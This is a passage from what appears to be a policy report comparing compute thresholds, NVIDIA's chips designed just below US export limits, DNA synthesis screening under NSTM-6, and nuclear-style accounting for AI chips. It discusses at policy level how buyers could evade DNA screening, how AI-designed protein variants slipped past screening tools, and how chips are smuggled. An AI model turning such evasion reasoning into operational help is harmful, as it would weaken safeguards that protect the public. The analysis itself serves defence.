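Lawmakers can schedule revisions. California requires its technology department to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, and the European Commission can amend the EU figure without a new law. This would avoid the long neglect of the supercomputer limits, but reviewers would still have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. It must rise about as fast as the largest training runs to single out the leading developers, but fall by a factor of e every year to catch a particular dangerous capability.

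A falling threshold soon covers people nobody meant to regulate. With e at 3, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 after five years. A training run of that size would cost less than $600,000 on today's H100s, so the rule would apply to university groups and small companies. Chip controls have the same problem, because detecting such a run would require monitoring buyers of a few hundred chips.

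Capability tests avoid the drift by measuring something closer to the hazard. A laboratory can test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, however much compute was used to train it. Such tests can guide decisions about releasing a model, but they come too late for export officials, who must decide on a shipment of chips before anyone has trained a model on them. Testers can also underestimate what a model can do if they fail to draw out its abilities, or if someone improves it afterwards.

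Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two AI governance researchers, argued in 2024 that training compute should serve only as an initial filter to select models for closer examination. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objected to compute thresholds the same year, arguing that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support them. Her objection is strongest against a rule that treats every model below the threshold as safe. The EU avoids this in principle, since the Commission can use other evidence to designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can also argue that it does not pose such a risk. Whether the Commission finds dangerous small models in time depends on its staff and on what developers tell it.

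A third option is to define the threshold relative to the frontier, for instance as one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This would keep the number of regulated developers small and remove the need to estimate e, but it would require an estimate of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. A relative threshold suits a government that mainly wants to stay ahead of a rival. It would be a dangerous choice for a government worried about terrorists, because a harmful model would no longer be covered once a leading developer had trained another with more than ten times its compute.

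## Products designed to fall just below a control threshold

A published threshold also affects what suppliers make. If a chip needs an export license at one speed but not at a slightly lower one, its maker can offer a slower version. This is supplier compliance engineering, a lawful redesign that takes a product out of the controlled class but keeps most of its value to the buyer. It differs from smuggling, which delivers the controlled product itself to a forbidden buyer, and from false declaration, as when a designer gives a foundry wrong performance figures for its chip. NVIDIA sold its slower chips for China openly, with accurate specifications.

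### NVIDIA's chips for China

The table lists the main chips that NVIDIA has sold or prepared for China under successive American rules. Speed is measured in total processing performance (TPP), and "links" are the direct connections between chips in a server.

| Limits at the time | Chip | Speed (TPP) | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: license at a TPP of 4,800 combined with data transfer of 600 GB/s | A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
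| Same | H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| October 2023: license at a TPP of 4,800, or less for dense chips | H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| April 2025: license at a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s, according to Reuters | RTX 6000D | Not published | None | 1,398 |
| January 2026: case-by-case review below a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s | H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

To stay outside the 2022 rule, NVIDIA slowed the links of its A100 and H100 but kept their arithmetic speed, which produced the A800 and H800. Slow links hardly matter when a model runs on one chip, but during training the chips must keep exchanging results. Suppose a group of H100s spends 20% of each training step exchanging data over these links, which run at 900 GB/s. On H800s that part takes 2.25 times as long, so the length of the whole step is multiplied by

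0.8 + 0.2 × 2.25 = 1.25

Engineers can recover much of the lost time by having the chips calculate while they exchange data, as DeepSeek did with V3. Both chips were therefore good for training as well as for running models.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also added a test of performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without this test, buyers could have assembled the same computing power from many small chips, each below the TPP limit. Under the new rule, a data-center chip needed a license if its TPP was at least 4,800, at least 2,400 with a density of 1.6 or more, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more.

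The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell outside all three tests. Two smaller chips that NVIDIA prepared at the same time were also close to the limits. The L20 had a density of about 3.1, and the L2 had a TPP of 1,544.

The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training, since it takes nearly seven H20s to match the peak speed of one H100, but it could be better for running models. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to generate each token of text, and the 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at eight bits per parameter. Ignoring other delays, an H20 reads those weights in 17.5 milliseconds and an H100 in about 21. The arithmetic for one token takes the H20 only half a millisecond. But a chip can serve many users each time it reads the weights, and the arithmetic increases with every user.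 The H100 is faster beyond about 40 simultaneous users, and more than four times as fast with 200.

Computer Weekly's *AI chip restrictions limit Nvidia H20 China exports* cites an estimate by Antonia Hmaidi of the Mercator Institute for China Studies that NVIDIA sold a million H20s to Chinese customers in 2024. Huawei shipped 200,000 Ascend chips that year. A million H20s have the arithmetic speed of about 150,000 H100s, but the memory bandwidth of 1.2 million H100s. The 2023 rule therefore restricted training models much more than running them.

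That distinction became less useful in early 2025. Developers were training reasoning models by having them generate many attempts at a problem and rewarding the successful ones. A chip that generates text quickly therefore also helps with training. heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* reports that Chinese companies had at first rejected NVIDIA's export chips but were now ordering more H20s for DeepSeek's models. Some companies may have been stocking up because they expected a ban.

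On April 9, 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Fortune (2025) reported that AMD's MI308 needed one too. NVIDIA then prepared the RTX 6000D, which used ordinary graphics memory and had a memory bandwidth 2 GB/s below the limit that Reuters reported. It suited smaller models but not large training runs. In September 2025, Chinese regulators told large companies to stop buying it.

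By then, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration had assured NVIDIA that it could resume H20 sales, just three months after stopping them.

NVIDIA did not weaken the H200 for China. According to JD Supra, the January 2026 rule carried out President Trump's December decision to allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is about a quarter below both of the rule's limits. The MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, is just below the speed limit, which suggests officials fitted the limits to chips they had already decided to allow. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and over 40% more memory bandwidth, so it is good for both training and running models. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the H200 is two generations behind NVIDIA's leading chips and that the administration never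 agreed to sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips.

### Why suppliers design to the limit

Suppose a chip's value to a buyer rises with its arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and link speed. If a rule limits only arithmetic speed, the most valuable chip a supplier can sell without a license has arithmetic speed just under the limit and as much memory bandwidth and link speed as possible. The H20 fits this description. Under the 2022 rule, NVIDIA could avoid the license requirement by reducing either arithmetic speed or link speed, and it reduced link speed because that lowered the chip's value to customers less.

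Chipmakers had a large financial incentive to design products just below the limit. NVIDIA sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the government introduced the license requirement (NVIDIA, 2025). A chip 1% below the limit could sell at nearly the full price, even to buyers whom the government would have refused a license for a chip 1% above it.

Suppliers can also act faster than regulators, because they can turn off or slow down parts of an existing design. News of the A800 came a month after the 2022 rule, and news of the H20 about three weeks after the 2023 rule. The government took 11 months from the first of those reports to control the A800. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day," but the government did not control the H20 until 17 months after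 it was reported.

Part of the delay comes from consulting the industry, which helps regulators avoid mistakes. But in its reply to comments on the 2022 rule, BIS wrote that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

### Motor drives and cold medicine

The nuclear trade has a similar case in frequency changers, which control the speed of electric motors and are needed in centrifuge plants. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list covers those that run at 600 hertz or more. Factories also use frequency changers for pumps and machine tools. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, limits many of its frequency changers to 590 hertz and cites export controls in its manuals. Because a manufacturer can impose such a limit in software, the group's list also covers software and keys that remove it.

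The resemblance to chips is limited. A drive that stops at 590 hertz cannot spin Iran's basic centrifuge at its usual speed of about 1,000 revolutions per second, so the redesign removes something an enrichment program needs and almost nothing an ordinary factory needs. Danfoss wanted to spare its ordinary customers a license application, whereas NVIDIA designed its chips for the buyers the government was trying to restrict. UN experts who monitored sanctions on Iran in the early 2010s also described attempts to buy goods rated below the listed parameters, but buyers can do that with existing products, without a supplier redesigning any.

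Drug precursors offer a closer match. After Congress regulated ephedrine-only tablets in 1993, some sellers switched to tablets that combined ephedrine with guaifenesin, a cough remedy. The new rules did not cover these tablets, and methamphetamine makers could still extract the ephedrine. As with the H800, the change in the product did little to prevent the use that worried the government. Congress did not extend the controls to these combination tablets until 1996.

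### Rules that are harder to design around

Regulators can limit several features at once, which leaves suppliers fewer features to preserve but makes the rules more complex. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule, and that other companies would block lawful sales out of caution. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations. Broader controls also cover products that nobody was worried about. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card, previously exempt because it lacked fast links, came under control when BIS dropped the link test. NVIDIA soon offered Chinese gamers the RTX 4090 D, with about a tenth fewer processing cores.

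An end-use control can make the design of each chip less important. The remote-access rule of November 2026 counts a data center's total TPP, so using more, slower chips does not help an operator stay below the threshold. The operator could still try to split the work between sites that are each below the threshold, so the rule counts linked data centers together, as the National Law Review explains. But exporters then have to find out who will use the chips, which is much harder than reading a specification sheet.

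Case-by-case licensing lets officials look beyond a chip's specifications. The January 2026 policy also discourages special versions for China. According to BIS, it covers only chips already on sale in the United States, and applicants must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory must check every shipment, although it may test only a sample of the chips. The policy caps exports of a chip at half the number American customers have received, so a chip made only for China would have a quota of zero. However, the count goes back to the chip's launch, so a popular chip starts with a large quota.

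Under this system, a supplier has less reason to alter its chips and more reason to influence the officials who grant licenses. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) describes a congressional summary of testimony by NVIDIA's top lawyer. The Commerce Department showed NVIDIA its proposed license conditions in early 2026. NVIDIA asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies for comments and passed them on to American officials. It is unclear whether the department adopted any changes the companies suggested. The department replied that agencies have long discussed conditions with applicants, and that the final conditions protected national security.

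Individual review can also allow large exports. Officials approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to ship between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee figures in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. If all had arrived, they would have raised China's AI computing power more than 40% above Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025.

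Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in July that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China was also restricting imports, and the first deliveries under Beijing's own approvals came in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). The American review was therefore only partly responsible for the low number.

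BIS can act most quickly by sending a letter to a single company, without first publishing a rule. It controlled the H20 this way. But a supplier that learns the limit can design a chip to fall just below it, even if the limit is unpublished, as NVIDIA evidently did with the RTX 6000D. Officials could prevent this by refusing licenses without explaining what they would accept, but companies would then have to invest in new chips without knowing whether they could sell them.

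### The suppliers' defense

NVIDIA maintains that it complied with the law. In November 2022 it told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program the chip to exceed it. On this view, a published limit defines what companies may sell, and if a product below it is dangerous, the government has set the limit in the wrong place. NVIDIA's vice-president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, also complained in January 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule would impose "bureaucratic control" over how American companies design and market their chips, according to Computer Weekly.

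This answers the charge of evasion well, but it does not show that the limits worked. A company can obey a rule and still supply most of what the rule was meant to withhold, as NVIDIA did with the H800. NVIDIA's defense is also weaker where it lobbied over the rules, as it did for the H200. According to Game Industry Library, the company has also warned investors of possible penalties in China, after antitrust regulators there made preliminary findings about the degraded products it sold to comply with American controls.

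A bright-line rule, which applies a fixed test without judgment by officials, works best when a product just below the line has little use for the harmful purpose, as with the 590-hertz drives. A chip's usefulness falls gradually with its performance, and NVIDIA releases new chips every year or two, so any fixed line soon has a valuable product just below it. Discretion suits such a market better, if officials use it consistently. But between April 2025 and January 2026, the same administration stopped sales of the H20, allowed them again and then opened the way for sales of a chip nearly seven times as fast.

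## Screening every order: DNA synthesis and the supplier who does not screen

DNA suppliers rely on transaction screening, in which anyone may place an order but the supplier checks both the order and the customer before filling it. For chips, a performance limit determines which ones a company may sell without a license. DNA suppliers cannot use a similar limit, because they make a harmless gene and a piece of a dangerous virus from the same four bases on the same machines.

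### The checks at a DNA company

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the screening procedure that companies and the US government worked out in 2009 and 2010. Later rules have kept its main steps.

Software first compares the ordered sequence with databases of known genes. Under the 2010 guidance, an order raised a concern if a stretch of it was more similar to a sequence from a regulated pathogen or toxin than to anything else in GenBank, the public database of DNA sequences. Different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, so the software also translates the order into protein and compares the protein sequences. Cells read DNA three bases at a time, so each of the two strands can be read from three starting points, and the software translates all six readings.

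The company also checks who is buying. Members of the main industry consortium ask for the customer's institution, shipping address, phone number and email, and check the name against government databases. If the order contains a sequence from a regulated pathogen, they verify the customer independently and ask what the DNA is for. When the software finds a match, an expert accepts the order, rejects it or asks for more information about the customer. A scientist without an institution can offer references.

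If doubts remain, the government advises the company to contact the FBI, whose field offices have coordinators for weapons of mass destruction. The company keeps its records for eight years, which is how long American prosecutors have to charge someone with possessing a biological agent for no peaceful purpose. Investigators can therefore trace an order for as long as a charge is possible.

### Why one careless supplier is enough

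Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning away a customer. Gammack, whose own company screens, warns that a provider that does not screen may win the order.

The direct cost of screening is modest on average. Suppose a 1,000-base gene sells for $70, an expert review costs $50 and 3% of orders need one. Reviews then cost $1.50 per order, about 2% of revenue. But the review costs most of what a flagged order brings in, and that share grows as DNA gets cheaper. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed to drop the experts and let software check orders against a fixed list. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough, and they withdrew the plan within months after other companies criticized it.

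A buyer with a harmful purpose needs only one supplier willing to fill the order. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* points out that companies have compiled their lists of dangerous sequences separately, so a customer could try several, hoping one would not flag the order. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a map of more than 700 known providers worldwide. Outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of them. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, so nobody knows how many would fill a dangerous order.

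Suppose a share s of suppliers would fill it, and a buyer approaches k of them at random. The chance that at least one says yes is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Besides their 80% goal for screening, Monrad and colleagues want 90% of providers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those caught the order, a buyer would still succeed 28% of the time with one attempt and 81% with five.

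Reporting improves these odds considerably. If each refusal leads the police to the buyer with probability r, a buyer who keeps trying gets the DNA before the police arrive with probability

s / (s + (1 − s) × r)

If each supplier has a 28% chance of filling a buyer's order, a buyer who keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually when nobody reports refusals. The chance falls to 44% if half of the refusals lead authorities to the buyer. Monrad and colleagues consider warning law enforcement increasingly important alongside refusing orders, and are now looking for better ways to do it.

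Both formulas assume that the buyer chooses suppliers without knowing which ones screen. A buyer who knows which company doesn't screen needs only one attempt and runs no risk of being reported. The group therefore also aims to keep outsiders unsure which providers might let an order through. Certification works against that goal, because the list that honest researchers use to find certified suppliers also shows which suppliers are missing from it.

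### From an industry protocol to federal policy

In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a 78-base fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London, after consulting scientists to make the order as harmless as possible. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to harmonize their screening, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Five companies founded its successor, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), on November 19, 2009. Eight days later the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance similar to the consortium's protocol.

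| Year | Measure | Shortest dangerous stretch to detect | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | IGSC protocol | No common figure | Member companies, by their own promise |
| 2010 | HHS guidance | 200 base pairs, in double-stranded DNA | Nobody |
| 2023 | Revised HHS guidance | 50 nucleotides | Nobody |
| 2024 | White House framework | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | Researchers with federal life-science funding |
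| 2026 | NSTM-6 | 50 nucleotides | Researchers with federal life-science funding, who must use certified suppliers |

Officials made the 2010 guidance voluntary because it would be easier to revise than a law and would not need a new regulator. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research center, found that most suppliers were following it. The institute also noted that federally funded scientists bought so much of the DNA sold in the United States that a condition on their grants would give suppliers a strong reason to comply. The government adopted such a condition in 2024.

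In 2018 Canadian researchers published the synthesis of horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox whose large genome had made the task seem infeasible. The US government began to review its screening guidance that year, let the review lapse and resumed it in 2020. The resulting guidance, HHS (2023), recommended that screening eventually cover every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, not only those from regulated organisms. HHS also asked makers of benchtop synthesizers to identify dangerous sequences before their machines made them, according to *synthetic nucleic acid screening* from ASPR, its preparedness office.

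The April 2024 framework made this advice a condition of federal life-science funding. It allowed exceptions for sequences that met the definition of a sequence of concern but had no known risk. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) told suppliers that they did not have to verify the customer's legitimacy for these sequences.

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the framework in January 2025, and in May he ordered agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement arrived 15 months late. Meanwhile, suppliers were left with a partly suspended framework. Its next stage, due on October 13, 2026, would require them to flag sequences based on their function as well as their resemblance to something on a list. Ram noted on October 2 that the promised guidance for that stage had not appeared. The guidance would have been hard to write, since the National Academies had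 concluded in 2010 that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease.

### What NSTM-6 requires

On November 5, 2026, the White House published NSTM-6, its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. The policy requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. It is being phased in over 340 days and takes full effect in October 2027. The most detailed account is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organization that has long worked on DNA screening.

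To qualify, suppliers must run orders of 50 nucleotides or more through a NIST-verified screener (software or a service). They also have to check who their customers are, report any order the screener flags and store their records for eight years or longer. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both screeners and suppliers with mock attacks, whereas suppliers previously vouched for themselves. Verified screeners will also send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a report no longer depends on the company that stands to lose the sale.

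The policy treats benchtop synthesizers somewhat like suppliers. A certified machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for working offline. This rule applies only to new machines, and 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, is concerned that laboratories already own many older ones. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins. A day after the policy came out, Monrad and colleagues wrote that, as far as they could tell, nobody was working full-time on securing benchtop machines.

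A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also affects payments under the False Claims Act, the American law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to supervise their scientists' purchases.

### Whom the policy leaves out

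Private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money are exempt. The policy calls for officials to apply it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders," but NTI finds no mechanism for doing so. Hopkins cites an estimate that about 75% of American life-science research is federally funded, but a university department with a grant and a biosafety office is an unlikely source of a biological attack. The rule protects the public mainly if suppliers that must screen orders from federally funded customers choose to screen all other orders too.

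Many probably will, since running two systems is a nuisance and the large companies already screen voluntarily. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to join them. Hopkins is more optimistic about suppliers abroad. American buyers make roughly 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and foreign companies that want federally funded customers must meet American standards. On this reasoning, US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. But the estimate concerns ordinary orders, and a buyer with something to hide would look for a supplier the rules don't reach.

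Laboratories can get some DNA without placing a synthesis order. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* notes that screening guidance has not traditionally covered ready-made DNA from repositories, and that academic laboratories also send each other material. Participants in the discussions that informed the framework generally wanted these channels to have customer checks too, for sequences from the most dangerous viruses.

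Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomes the policy but considers its exemption for sequences under 50 nucleotides a weakness. Monrad and colleagues report that, because of new assembly techniques, screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, and that they are working on ways to screen shorter fragments. The 50-nucleotide limit, like a compute threshold, therefore becomes a worse measure of hazard as techniques improve.

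NIST's duties under the policy are also subject to available funding, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, doubts that the money will arrive in time. A later administration could revise the policy without Congress's approval.

### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Two bipartisan bills would give screening a basis in law. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. It would require private suppliers to screen orders, whoever the customer is. The House bill is H.R. 10197. Neither had passed by November 12, when NTI urged the sponsors to combine them and aim to get the result enacted early in the next Congress. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce the combined version as a new bill in 2027.

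Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. On June 3, 2026, researchers, technologists and former White House officials published an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping (reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Large synthesis companies favor a law because it would bind the competitors that undercut them. It would also benefit them because, as Hopkins warns, big companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

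No other major market has a binding national rule yet.

| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Guidance for suppliers and users, October 2024 | Published, voluntary |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025: mandatory screening, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill, with mandatory screening | Stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |
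| China | None | Large suppliers such as BGI have joined the IGSC and say they screen |

China is the largest market without national guidance. Zakaria and colleagues think many governments, particularly in poorer countries, have not considered screening yet and are not opposed to it. If so, free software and technical help could persuade more suppliers to screen. The nonprofit IBBIS and SecureDNA, which began at MIT, already offer free screening tools. SecureDNA compares orders with its database while both are encrypted, so customers do not have to reveal commercial secrets and nobody can read the database as a catalog of dangerous sequences.

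### Two tests of screening

Both tests came before NSTM-6. In one, made public in 2024, Esvelt and two colleagues, Rey Edison and Shay Toner, ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 DNA suppliers, with the FBI's approval. They reported that 36 suppliers shipped them. The United States regulates the reconstructed virus because the 1918 pandemic killed tens of millions of people.

The result is alarming, but it comes with caveats. A single fragment cannot cause an infection, and US law generally does not restrict owning one. The buyers worked in biosecurity, so a supplier that looked into them might have had grounds to approve the sale. Esvelt also co-founded SecureDNA, which benefits if suppliers adopt better software. Even so, 36 of 38 suppliers filled the orders, including some that had publicly committed to screening. That is far from the 90% success rate that Monrad and colleagues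 want. On this evidence, persuading more companies to join the existing system would not have been enough.

The other test examined the software and involved no purchases. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI design programs to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern. Four screening tools missed many of the corresponding DNA sequences. *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* (Hindustan Times) points out that the researchers did not make any of the proteins, so they did not show that the altered versions would be harmful.

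The researchers told the toolmakers before publishing, and most toolmakers updated their software. Afterwards the tools caught about 97% of the versions that the researchers' models judged most likely to keep their function. This is encouraging, because a handful of toolmakers could fix a weakness that affected many suppliers. But the fix reached only suppliers that used the updated tools, and missing 3% still lets many designs through if someone can easily generate thousands of new ones. Hopkins therefore wants NIST to certify screening tools by what they can detect instead of by which list they use. Monrad and colleagues, who have spent years promoting screening, concede that it may one day be less robust than they had hoped.

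### Chip sellers and cloud providers

The weakest-supplier problem is much smaller for advanced AI chips. A few companies design nearly all of them, so a government can put every important seller under the same rule, which would be impossible with 700 DNA companies in dozens of countries. Checks are also cheap compared with the price of the chips. A server with eight leading chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, so even a $1,000 background check would add less than half a percent.

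But chip companies have a stronger motive to resist controls. DNA suppliers can ask for mandatory screening because almost none of their customers are dangerous, so a strict rule costs them few sales. Chip controls, by contrast, have cost NVIDIA much of its Chinese business.

There are also more suppliers further down the supply chain. Distributors resell chips and cloud companies rent them out, so a buyer refused by NVIDIA and the largest cloud companies can still look for a smaller one that checks its customers less carefully. The 2030 goals for DNA suggest what to expect if one in five of these companies is careless. US rules already require some chip sellers to check their customers, but such checks help only if the small companies carry them out and report refusals, so that the next company knows the buyer has been turned down.

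The greatest advantage of DNA screening is that an order specifies exactly what the customer will receive, and a computer can compare it with known pathogens in seconds. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer is renting and for how long, and can measure their power use and the traffic between them. These measurements may show whether the customer is training a large model or running one, but not what the model is for. A provider that could read the customer's code and data would know more, but many customers would object, and developers themselves often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training.

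There is also no list of dangerous computations to compare a job with, so cloud providers cannot use encrypted comparison, which SecureDNA uses to protect customers' secrets. They have to rely on the customer's identity and the size of the job. Size is a better signal for chips than for DNA, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips for months, while a dangerous DNA order can look small and ordinary. A cloud provider can also stop a training run if it becomes suspicious three weeks in, whereas a DNA supplier cannot recall a package it has shipped.

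A customer who owns the chips outright is like a laboratory with its own benchtop synthesizer. Under NSTM-6, a new synthesizer must receive a screener's permission before each job. Engineers could in principle build a similar lock into AI chips, but whoever granted permission would still have to decide which computations to allow.

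## Tracking the input after it is sold

A cloud provider can cut off a suspicious customer because the chips are in its own building. A company that sells chips outright loses that control, and the buyer may move them, resell them or use them for something else. An input is observable after sale if authorities can later establish where it is and what its holder is doing with it. Authorities may be able to establish only one of these. For example, an inspector can find every chip in the right building and still not know what the chips have computed.

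### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that have no nuclear weapons must let the IAEA inspect all their peaceful nuclear material. Each state starts by declaring its plants and what they hold. Inspectors divide a plant into areas and choose points where the operator can measure what enters, leaves and stays. The operator records every movement and, usually once a year, measures everything on hand. The IAEA (2022) defines the difference between the books and the measured stock as material unaccounted for (MUF):

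MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Reactor fuel comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can count, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) at a reactor should be zero. Plants that handle powder, gas or liquid rarely get zero, because measurements have errors and some material sticks in the pipes. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.2% at enrichment plants, 1% at plants that separate plutonium and 25% at waste stores.

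Suppose a small reprocessing plant starts with 20 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400, ships 390 and measures 27 at the end:

MUF = 20 + 400 − 390 − 27 = 3 kg

An error of 1% on the 400 kilograms handled is 4 kilograms, so a gap of 3 kilograms is unremarkable. If inspectors accept a false alarm in one out of 20 balances where nothing is missing, they investigate any gap above 1.645 × 4, or about 6.6 kilograms. They would then investigate a real loss of 8 kilograms, the significant quantity for plutonium, only about 64% of the time, and the loss would have to reach 13 kilograms for a 95% chance. The error grows with the size of the plant, so a plant that separates eight tons a year has an error of about 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs.

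Inspectors therefore add up the MUF over successive periods rather than relying on one annual figure, since random errors partly cancel while repeated losses accumulate. They also compare one plant's reported shipments with the next plant's reported receipts. The agency compares reports of trade between countries in the same way and sends members a statement of the results twice a year.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. Some seals contain a battery-powered circuit that records when anyone opens them, and others have unique markings that inspectors check later. A broken seal does not prove that anything is missing, so inspectors measure the material again. They also wipe surfaces with ultraclean cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can detect microscopic traces of uranium and determine how enriched it is. If a plant has declared only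 reactor fuel, a particle of highly enriched uranium needs an explanation.

### Iraq's undeclared program and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. In the 1980s inspectors regularly checked the research reactor fuel it had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and that summer they uncovered a separate enrichment program. Iraq was enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned as inefficient. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the routine inspections did not cover. Iraq had enriched little more than a kilogram of uranium, none of it to bomb grade, but it had built a large plant at Tarmiya and was building another.

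The balance for the declared fuel was correct. A material balance can show that declared uranium is missing, but it cannot detect uranium that a state never declared.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can adopt in addition to their existing agreements. States that do so must also declare uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for an inspection. They can also take environmental samples at other places they specify, but sampling across a wide area requires the board's approval.

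South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004. That August the government disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000. More than 140 states now have a protocol in force, but adopting one is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying its own in 2021.

### Counting chips

Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium because, like fuel assemblies, they are separate items that can each carry a serial number. If none are missing, the count should match the records exactly. However, a missing chip is much harder to find than missing plutonium, because it isn't radioactive, it leaves no particles on the walls, and a server with eight chips fits on a pallet. Nothing in an ordinary chip shows which model it helped to train, whereas the composition of spent fuel shows roughly how long the fuel was in a reactor.

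No authority keeps a worldwide account of AI chips. NVIDIA has records of what it sold, customs offices have records of what importers declared, and data center operators have records of what they installed, but nobody routinely compares them. Researchers have to estimate the number of smuggled chips from known cases.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to estimate how many chips smugglers brought into China in 2024. It estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a median of 10%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) also covers 2025 and compares its results with those of CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk.

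| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch combined two estimates. The first started with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left lawful supply chains, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced that total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. The second estimate multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by their likely sales and came to about 700,000.

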